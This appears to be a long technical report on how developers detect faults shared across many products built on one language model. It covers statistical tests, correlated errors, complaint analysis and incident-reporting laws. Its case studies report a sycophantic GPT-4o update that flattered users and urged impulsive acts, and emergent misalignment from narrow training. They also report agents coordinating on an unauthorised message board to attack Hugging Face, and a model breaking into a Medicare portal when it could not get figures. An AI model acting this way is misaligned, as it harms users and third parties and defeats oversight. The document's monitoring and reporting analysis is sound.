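An update can push different uses in opposite directions. If the rate rises to 1.4 per 1,000 in half the uses and falls to 0.6 in the other half, the pooled count stays at about 1,000, so the update appears to have had no effect. The developer can check for this by measuring how widely the counts are spread. For each use, they square the difference between the actual and expected counts and divide by the expected count. With no change, the 400 results add up to about 400, with a standard deviation of 31. In this example they would add up to about 560, more than five standard deviations higher.

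A change in the mix of traffic can shift the overall rate even when the model has not changed. Suppose the rate is 10.8 per 1,000 in storytelling products and 0.8 per 1,000 everywhere else. If storytelling grows from 2% to 4% of traffic, the overall rate rises from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000, the same increase as before. The developer can avoid this by giving each use the same weight before and after the update, or by having both versions answer the same requests.

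One large product can also cause the whole increase. If it supplies half of the million responses and its rate alone rises from 1.0 to 1.4 per thousand, the pooled count again reaches 1,200. The developer can distinguish this from a general shift by counting the uses that have three or more faults. In the original example, with 2,500 responses from each use, about 182 of the 400 uses would have that many at the old rate and about 231 at the new one. That difference is nearly five standard deviations, and a single product could not cause it because it can change the count by at most one.

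The most serious difficulty is that responses from the same use resemble one another. They share a system prompt, documents and often the same customers, and something unusual in any of these can cause many faults at once. As with repeated responses to one user, this multiplies the variance of the count by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of responses per use and r is the correlation between them. With 2,500 responses per use, a correlation of 0.001 reduces the shift from 6.3 standard deviations to 3.4, and a correlation of 0.01 reduces it to 1.2, which could easily be chance. Checking more responses from the same uses hardly helps, so the developer needs to sample more uses.

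Agents running on the same model can be correlated far more strongly than this. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, so the ten carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market that combined their forecasts was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent alone (70.2%).

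Some influences affect every use at once. A popular film about goblins would increase mentions of them in storytelling, homework and software products in the same week, and adding more uses would not remove the effect. The developer can control for this by randomly assigning requests to the old and new versions during the same period.

The last problem is the number of comparisons. OpenAI counted goblins only because a researcher had noticed a few. A developer who wants to find such habits without a hint could count every word. Suppose the developer takes equal samples from two versions of the model, and 10,000 uncommon words each appear 15 times across the two samples. Even if the model has not changed, about 590 of those words will appear at least 11 times in the second sample by chance, an apparent rise of 175% or more.

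The usual remedy is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of reported changes that are false. For each word, the developer works out a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. They then sort the m words from the lowest p-value to the highest and find the last position k at which

p-value at position k ≤ k × q / m,

where q is the false discovery rate they will accept. They report the words in the first k positions and ignore the rest. This is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It works because, among m unchanged words, about m × t will have a p-value below t. If the developer reports k words with p-values up to t, the false share is therefore at most about m × t / k, and the rule keeps that below q.

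Suppose 50 of the 10,000 words have really changed, by enough to give them very low p-values, and the developer sets q at 10%. The procedure will report about 55 words, of which five or six are false. A p-value threshold of 0.05 would produce about 500 false reports. Dividing 0.05 by 10,000 would limit the chance of any false report to 5%, but that threshold is over 100 times as strict as the procedure's and might exclude many of the real changes.

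False-discovery control can't make up for too little data. If the developer tested the 400 uses separately for the rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000, a use would need at least 11 faults to qualify on its own, and only three are expected, so the procedure would probably report nothing. It makes sense to pool the data across uses for each behaviour first, then correct for the number of behaviours. The basic version of the procedure also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. When many tests depend on the same event, such as the goblin film, they can produce many false reports at once.

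### How training for one use changes others

A pooled test can show that a change is widespread, but not why. One reason, as with the goblins, is that training a model for one purpose can change its behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a much more worrying case, in which models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that nobody trained the model to behave badly in general.

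Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the resulting misbehaviour as broad but uneven. A model may answer one test question acceptably and the next one badly. They measured how narrow training changed a model's activations, and found that the changes on test questions overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on the training examples. This suggests that narrow training shifts the model's internal activity in a similar direction for many requests, not only for the kind it was trained on.

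They also tried different learning schedules for one narrow task, looking for a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better in general. They found no strong example. However, activations recorded on the test questions alone, before the narrow training, helped predict which answers would go wrong afterwards. If that result holds for larger models, a developer might be able to use it to choose which unrelated uses to check first.

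*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studies the same question with goblins. To make training data, the researchers had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer 10,000 ordinary requests under a system prompt that described a nerdy mentor and told it to always include a goblin. They kept only the answers that mentioned one. In one example, a user asks for the time in Perth and the answer includes ancient goblin wisdom. Unlike OpenAI's investigators, the researchers planted the habit themselves, so they already know its cause and can concentrate on where it appears.

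These results suggest that companies should test a shared model they have trained further on requests unrelated to their training examples. A handful of such requests would not be enough, because the effects are uneven.

### Errors shared by different models

Comparing uses of one model reveals the faults they share, but some of those faults may be common to language models in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one set of questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Across 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even after the researchers accounted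 for who made each model.

The random baseline overstates how correlated the models' errors are, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of the three wrong options attracts 70% of all mistakes and the others attract 15% each. Two independent models would then agree on 53.5% (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²) of the questions that both get wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how strongly each question's wrong options attract other models.

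Questions also differ in difficulty. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that neither model ever fails, and each model fails on 40% of the rest, both will be wrong on 8%, even though neither influences the other. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two sets of questions by giving each model an ability and each question a difficulty, then looking for any correlation left over. Most of the correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

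That is not conclusive, because they had to estimate difficulty from the same models' mistakes. The leftover correlation almost disappeared when they included only OpenAI's models, and returned as they added models from other companies. If every model in the comparison fails a question because of a shared fault, the question simply looks hard. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that a claim of excess agreement means little unless the researcher states the baseline and the set of models.

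A developer who studies the uses of only one model can't easily tell whether an error comes from a fault in that model or from the difficulty of the question. For example, if every product built on the model gives the wrong answer to a question about an obscure drug, either explanation may be correct. Testing several unrelated models on the same question would help, though not conclusively, since they may share the fault.

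More recent studies have found strong correlations between models' errors in other kinds of work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 once the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. Unlike in the multiple-choice tests, errors were not noticeably more alike within model families than between them. Mistakes in the answer key can make every model look wrong at once, so the researchers tried removing the suspect items, about 5.5% of the total, but this made little difference.

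Models used as graders have the same weakness, and in their case there is some evidence of what they share. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the largest component of the correlation between graders' errors reflected how difficult each item was. The second largest separated graders prompted to choose between two replies from those prompted to score one reply on a scale, and graders from the same family of models differed on this component. A change of prompt can therefore change which mistakes a model makes, which is one reason a fault may be common in one product and absent from another.

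### People whom every system fails

Correlated errors matter most to the people they affect. *Picking on the Same Person* defines a *systemic failure* as a case where every system a person deals with fails them. It measures the problem by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if errors were independent.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for systemic failures in commercial services that recognise speech, analyse the sentiment of text or identify facial expressions. On one set of spoken commands, the services of Microsoft, IBM and Google had error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% (not necessarily in that order). If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of recordings. They failed together on 12.9%, nearly five times as many. On each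 of the 11 datasets, all three services failed together more often than independent errors would predict. The researchers did not adjust for difficulty, because a recording that is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another, or for a person.

Improving one system did little for people whom every system failed. When a service became more accurate from one year to the next, items that both competitors got wrong made up 27% of those it could have corrected but only 10% of those it did. In one case Amazon's service corrected 303 items, and at least one competitor had already got each of them right. A developer who tracks only the overall error rate would see the improvement but miss that it did not help the worst-served users.

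*Picking on the Same Person* found that sharing training data generally made systemic failures more common, but the results for sharing models were mixed. In experiments on images, systems adapted from a common model had fewer systemic failures, relative to the expected rate, than systems trained separately from scratch. Systems that kept the common model unchanged and trained only a final layer had more of these failures than systems that adjusted all its parameters. Most products built on today's language models also leave the parameters unchanged and change only the prompt, so they may inherit more of the model's faults than a retrained version would. This is a guess, because the experiments used much smaller models on classification tasks.

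Whether shared errors leave more people worse off depends on the setting. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly picked language model to choose the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with an expected 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants at random, though some of the 20% may have been unsuited to the job. In the paper's simulation of the whole market, where each applicant could take only one job, those who were hired got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model.

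Kleinberg and Raghavan warned about shared algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), but Raghavan has since argued that critics overstate part of the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that with 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job however many algorithms the firms use. They accept that a variety of algorithms can make better use of information. But a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, because each outcome follows directly from one ranking instead of from many that interact.

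The argument about fixed numbers does not apply to most faults in language models. The number of people who receive a wrong drug dose, for example, is not fixed, so a fault in a widely used model can increase it. The argument about detection applies better, because when one model serves a thousand products, someone who can see all of them has a thousand places to notice a fault, and removing one cause may correct it everywhere.

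### Who can see the pattern

In practice, few people can see more than one or two uses.

| | Can examine | Usually cannot examine |
|---|---|---|
| The provider of the model | Training data, rewards, traffic in its own products | What happens to people afterwards, much of the traffic in other companies' products |
| A company that builds on the model | Its own prompts, traffic and customer complaints | Other companies' traffic, the model's training |
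| A user | Their own conversations and what came of them | Everyone else's conversations |

Usually only the provider can trace a behaviour to a reward, as OpenAI did. A company that builds on the model might see three faults where it used to see two or three, and it cannot know that 399 other companies have the same slight increase. If it does notice a change, it may blame its own prompt.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) reports that people using GPT-5.5 with OpenClaw, a tool for running agents, were the first to notice the model's goblin habit. One of them wondered why their agent had "suddenly" become a goblin. User complaints also exposed an overly flattering ChatGPT update in 2025. Such complaints can reveal a behaviour once enough people compare their experiences in public, but they don't show how often it occurs.

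*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, describes a test of the models' habit of mentioning goblins. The author spent about an hour putting a few prompts to five GPT models, ten times each. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in two of 50 replies, neither from GPT-5.5. Asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. The author took the results as evidence against training on feedback as the cause, and leaned slightly towards coding personalities instead. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI reported that it had traced the habit to a reward for a chat personality.

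Ten replies were far too few, because the true rate could be as high as 26% even if none of them contained a goblin. The prompts may also have lacked whatever triggers the habit. One reader who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and said they liked the goblins reported that goblins and tiny hats then appeared in every other turn.

LM Arena, a site where people compare models, was in a much better position because it could count creature words across its own traffic for a series of GPT models. Its plot confirmed that the habit was real. It also ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction that suppressed goblins in Codex. Sites and services that pass requests to many models can compare them on similar traffic, but they can't see how the models were trained.

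Outsiders can sometimes find statistical clues that models share components. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published connection between the two. A match that close suggests a common origin but does not prove it. *Picking on the Same Person* notes that outsiders can often measure shared failures by sending requests to the systems, but that finding out which components the systems use may be nearly impossible. Evidence of shared failures could justify giving auditors access to that information. Following the same person across different companies' products is harder, because privacy rules often prevent it.

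The pattern can also be spread across many runs inside a single company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research, a safety organisation involved in the investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Investigators could see what one agent did from its record, but they had to read many records together to see how the agents divided the work. The runs were also far from independent samples, because one agent's message could change what hundreds of others did next.

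The investigators depended on OpenAI for the material they could see. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes three visits to OpenAI's premises. After METR pointed out gaps in the transcripts, OpenAI arranged the third visit and supplied a fuller set. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the three investigators found it "completely infeasible" to analyse the material by hand in the time they had. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and found that agents were unreliable at this kind of work. They did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have detected it.

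## What complaints and incident reports catch and miss

Users sometimes notice failures that no developer has thought to look for. They complain to the company whose product they use, post examples online or, occasionally, talk to a journalist. An *incident report* is a record of harm or malfunction that a user, company, journalist or authority makes after the event. These reports can come from any use, including business products whose traffic the model's developer rarely reads. But they cover only a small and uneven share of failures.

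### From a failure to a pattern

Four things have to happen before complaints reveal a pattern. Someone has to notice a failure, blame the model for it and report it, and then somebody has to connect that report with similar ones. Suppose a model gives 10,000 wrong answers of the same kind. Users notice 20% of them, blame the model for 30% of those, and report 1% of the ones they blame on it. The number of reports is

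10,000 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 0.01 = 6.

As an illustration, if a model serves a thousand products with equal traffic, each run by a different company, and an error leads to six reports, there is a 98.5% chance that the reports go to six different companies. Each company then has one odd complaint and little reason to suspect the model they share.

A pupil who learns a false rule from a tutoring product can't recognise the mistake unless they already know the correct rule. If they later fail a test, they will probably blame themselves. An office worker who spots a wrong figure may correct it without reporting it, because that is quicker than filling in a form. A company that receives a complaint may never tell the model's provider.

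In this example, each failure has a 0.06% chance of producing a report. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the model would have to fail about 5,000 times to give a 95% chance of at least one report. At a billion responses a day, that would take five days for a failure that occurs once in a million responses, and 500 days for one that occurs once in 100 million.

The share of failures that people report also depends heavily on the kind of failure. Here are three faults that each occur 10,000 times, again with invented percentages:

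| Fault | Noticed | Blamed on the model | Reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign words in the middle of a reply | 90% | 95% | 1% | 86 |
| Wrong answer | 20% | 30% | 1% | 6 |
| Too much agreement with the user | 2% | 30% | 1% | 0.6 |

Stray foreign words and excessive agreement are equally common, but a developer who judged by the number of complaints would conclude that stray foreign words were over 140 times as common.

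A single good report can still be very useful. It may include the conversation and explain what the reply led to, which a transcript alone doesn't show. It can also give a developer the description of the failure needed to write a grader's instructions or estimate a rate.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

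OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of test questions. In an A/B test, where some users get the new version and others keep the old one, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's researchers were already studying related behaviour, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

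The A/B test measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A fault that pleases people looks like an improvement on all of these measures. Suppose the share of rated replies that get a thumbs-up rises from 80% to 82%, but one reply in a thousand now encourages a rash decision. Over 10,000 rated replies, that means 200 more thumbs-ups and about ten harmful replies, some of which also get a thumbs-up. A larger A/B test would only have measured the higher approval more precisely.

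User ratings may also have helped cause the problem, because the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated their effects. More generally, a model trained on complaints may learn to avoid causing complaints rather than to avoid failures.

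The fault was common and blatant, so feedback exposed it within days. A milder version might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The people most affected may be the least likely to object, like the Claude users who approved of potentially disempowering conversations.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a release over problems such as deception and poor reliability, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. For some releases, it planned an early trial with users who volunteer to give feedback. Testers and volunteers might find faults that OpenAI hasn't yet identified, which the sycophancy tests aren't designed to do.

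### Three bugs in Claude's infrastructure

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's responses had got worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The complaints became more frequent and persistent, and by late August the company had opened an investigation. It found three separate bugs in the systems that run the model:

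| Bug | Began | Effect | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Poorer responses | Sonnet 4 |
| A server had the wrong settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler, which translates code for the chips, made errors | 25–26 August | The most probable next token sometimes vanished from the choices | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |

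The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long ones. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

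Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's later requests were likely to go there too, so some users got many poor responses while others got none. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. People who compared their experiences online were therefore likely to contradict one another.

Suppose users complain about one response in 1,000 when the request goes to the right server, and about one in 100 when it goes to the wrong one. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, total complaints rise by only 7%, which could easily be ordinary variation. With 16% misrouted, they rise to 2.4 times the normal level. But if each complaint came with a record of which server had answered, the developer could find the bug much earlier, because the misrouted 0.8% of requests would account for 7.5% of complaints, more than nine times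 their share of traffic. Anthropic says it lacked a clear way to connect the reports to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it did not immediately suspect the routine change it had made that day.

The third bug was hard to reproduce even with a good complaint. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024 after finding that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token. In August 2025, engineers fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the bug's behaviour.

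Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that chooses a wrong word and then corrects itself can still get the test answer right, but a person reading the reply would notice the mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The bugs began after the models' release, so no replay before release could have found them.

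Anthropic had deployed fixes for all three bugs by mid-September. It replaced the approximate method with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency, and added a check for unexpected characters before deployment. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Users' reports were still useful during the investigation. After reversing the faulty change for Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed complaints about Opus 3 that matched the same bug and reversed the change there too.

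### Public collections of incidents

Several organisations collect reports about many companies' AI systems. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies mainly on people to submit news articles and other public accounts. Editors review the submissions and group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that uses software to find relevant news articles and group them by event.

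Both collections depend mostly on what journalists choose to cover, so they are likely to over-represent deaths, lawsuits, famous companies, and failures that are easy to show in a screenshot. They probably also favour countries with a large press and languages that the collections' editors or software handle well. Journalists don't report a wrong dose that makes one person slightly ill, even if the same thing happens separately to 10,000 people.

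The number of entries is not a failure rate, because it also depends on how much people use the systems and how likely a failure is to attract attention:

entries = responses × failure rate × chance that a failure leads to an entry.

Suppose the number of responses doubles, press interest doubles the chance that a failure gets an entry, and the failure rate halves. The collection will gain twice as many entries even though the models fail half as often. Nobody can separate these factors using the entries alone.

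It is also unclear what should count as one incident. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), on the company's public status page, recorded the problems of August and September 2025 as a single incident. The engineers counted three bugs, and a count of poor responses would have been far larger. One chatbot reply ridiculed by a newspaper can also be recorded as one incident, so a simple count would give it the same weight as those two months of problems.

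Complaints and incident reports are better suited to showing that a kind of failure can happen than to measuring how often it does. A developer can read the reports, check whether its own graders would recognise each failure, and write new instructions for the failures they would miss. For example, a company that builds a legal assistant can learn from reports of lawyers who submitted invented cases to a court, even if it doesn't know how often models invent them.

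### Unusual shares of complaints

Drug regulators face a similar problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, and regulators often don't know how many people took a drug or how many side effects went unreported. Regulators therefore look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of one drug's reports.

A developer could do the same with complaints. Suppose it has 20,000 of them, sorted by product and type of fault:

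| | Invented quotations | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring product | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other products | c = 190 | d = 18,810 | 19,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* is

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)].

Here it is 0.03/0.01, or 3, so invented quotations make up three times as large a share of the tutoring product's complaints as of everyone else's. For an approximate 95% confidence interval, the developer multiplies and divides the ratio by

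exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d))).

This factor is about 1.46, which gives an interval from 2.1 to 4.4. In 2001, Evans, Waller and Davis proposed using the ratio for drug reports. They suggested investigating when there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and the value from a standard chi-squared test is at least 4. The example meets all three conditions, with a chi-squared value of about 35.

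The main advantage is that the developer doesn't need to know how much traffic each product has. If the tutoring product had twice as many users, or if its users were twice as ready to complain about everything, a and b would both double and the ratio would stay the same. However, the ratio does not show that invented quotations are three times as common in the product, because teachers may check quotations more carefully than other people do.

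A surge of other complaints can hide a real problem. If the tutoring product breaks down for a day and gets 2,000 complaints about the breakdown, the share of complaints about invented quotations falls to 30 out of 3,000, or 1%, and the ratio falls to 1. Publicity can have the opposite effect. After a newspaper article about invented quotations in schoolwork, more people will look for and report them, even if the model has not changed.

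This comparison can't reveal a fault that grows equally in every use, which is its biggest weakness for a developer looking for cross-use behaviour. If an update tripled the number of invented quotations everywhere, the ratios between products would barely change. The developer should instead compare complaints about the new version with complaints about the old one. If the number of other complaints stayed the same, the share about invented quotations would rise from 1.1% to 3.2%, a ratio of 2.9.

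Somebody also has to pool the complaints from different companies. In the earlier example, the six reports were at six companies, so no company would reach the minimum of three, and the provider might see none of the reports. A developer who tests thousands of combinations of product and fault has to allow for some standing out by chance, as with counting words.

### Estimating the number of unreported faults

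A developer with two lists of faults from different sources can estimate how many faults are on neither list. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 30% of the population.

Suppose complaints have revealed 60 different faults and an audit of traffic has revealed 40, with 12 on both lists. Complaints therefore caught 12/40, or 30%, of the faults in the audit. If they also caught 30% of all faults, the total is 60/0.3, or 200. In general,

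total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of faults on both. The two lists contain 88 different faults, so about 112 are missing from both, a number that the Good–Turing estimate can't provide.

With small lists, the formula tends to give too high a total. Statisticians usually correct it to

(n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1,

which here gives 191. The standard error is about 38, so an approximate 95% interval runs from 118 to 265.

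The interval is valid only if being on one list doesn't make a fault more or less likely to be on the other. This is doubtful for model failures. Suppose there are 200 faults, 40 conspicuous and 160 obscure, and each list includes a conspicuous fault 75% of the time and an obscure one 5% of the time. On average, each list will contain 38 faults, and about 23 will be on both, nearly all of them conspicuous. The first formula then gives a total of about 63 faults. The two lists together contain about 53, so the developer would think that about ten were missing when about 147 were.

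The estimate is also too low when sources copy one another or draw on the same material. Two incident collections that rely on the same newspapers might each have 100 entries, with 90 in common. The formula would give a total of 111 incidents, which suggests that the collections are nearly complete, although both would miss everything the newspapers did not report.

The estimate can also be too high. If a developer fixes faults as soon as users complain about them, a later audit will find fewer of those faults, and the overlap will shrink. The overlap will also look too small if the developer fails to match reports of the same fault, which users and auditors may describe in different words. If the developer failed to match four of the 12 shared faults, the first formula would give 300 instead of 200. A third list can help show whether two lists depend on each other, but not if all three miss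 the same faults. The method provides no information about faults that users can't notice and graders don't recognise.

### Legal duties to report incidents

Governments can require companies to report incidents, so that authorities don't have to rely on volunteers and the press. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals or a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If necessary, the provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

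This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a later law has postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment, education and border control, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. As of December 2026, Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect.

The EU AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. This duty is more relevant than Article 73 to a model that serves thousands of products, but the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover it. The Commission says Article 73 should help detect risks early, and it wants its approach to align with the OECD's incident monitor.

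California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers:

- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that results in death or injury;
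- loss of control over a model that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a chemical weapon attack.

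New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

None of these laws is well suited to many small harms. Suppose a chat model recommends a wrong dose that makes 10,000 people mildly ill. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires serious harm to a person's health or another listed outcome, and most chat products are not high-risk systems. In California, the cases would not count as a single incident of a listed kind. If a fault in a budgeting product cost 30 million people $50 each, the law would not count it as one catastrophe, even though the losses would total $1.5 billion.

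The EU definition is broader than California's. One serious injury can qualify, and so can a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A slight bias against some applicants in a recruitment system might qualify, even if no single decision looked suspicious. But the time limit for reporting starts only when the provider, or in some cases the company using the system, becomes aware of the incident. A provider that never compares enough decisions to find the bias would not know to report it.

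### The Medicare portal

A serious event can also go undetected for months. In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the model internally for training and evaluation, not in production. The model was supposed to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). When it had trouble getting the figures, it took unauthorised actions that gave it access to internal files. The portal held aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

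Documents released by the Australian parliament show how long each step took. The dates below, apart from the last, come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
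| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

Nobody at the agency seems to have noticed the intrusion. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. OpenAI had records of what the agent did, but found the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, a review it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The review also found unauthorised activity at three other Australian agencies. OpenAI had the records that connected all four agencies, while each agency could examine only its own systems.

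The notification was slow as well. OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public, and the agency's staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI said in the email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. Anews reports that by the end of September, OpenAI was saying that the model had. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the unauthorised access and its response.

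A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 15 days of 12 August, the agency would have learned of the breach by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The 54 days before that would have been the same. The breach would probably not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, since it killed or injured nobody and was far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

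At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches and had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). OpenAI is now checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, so some of the breaches it finds could be about a year old.
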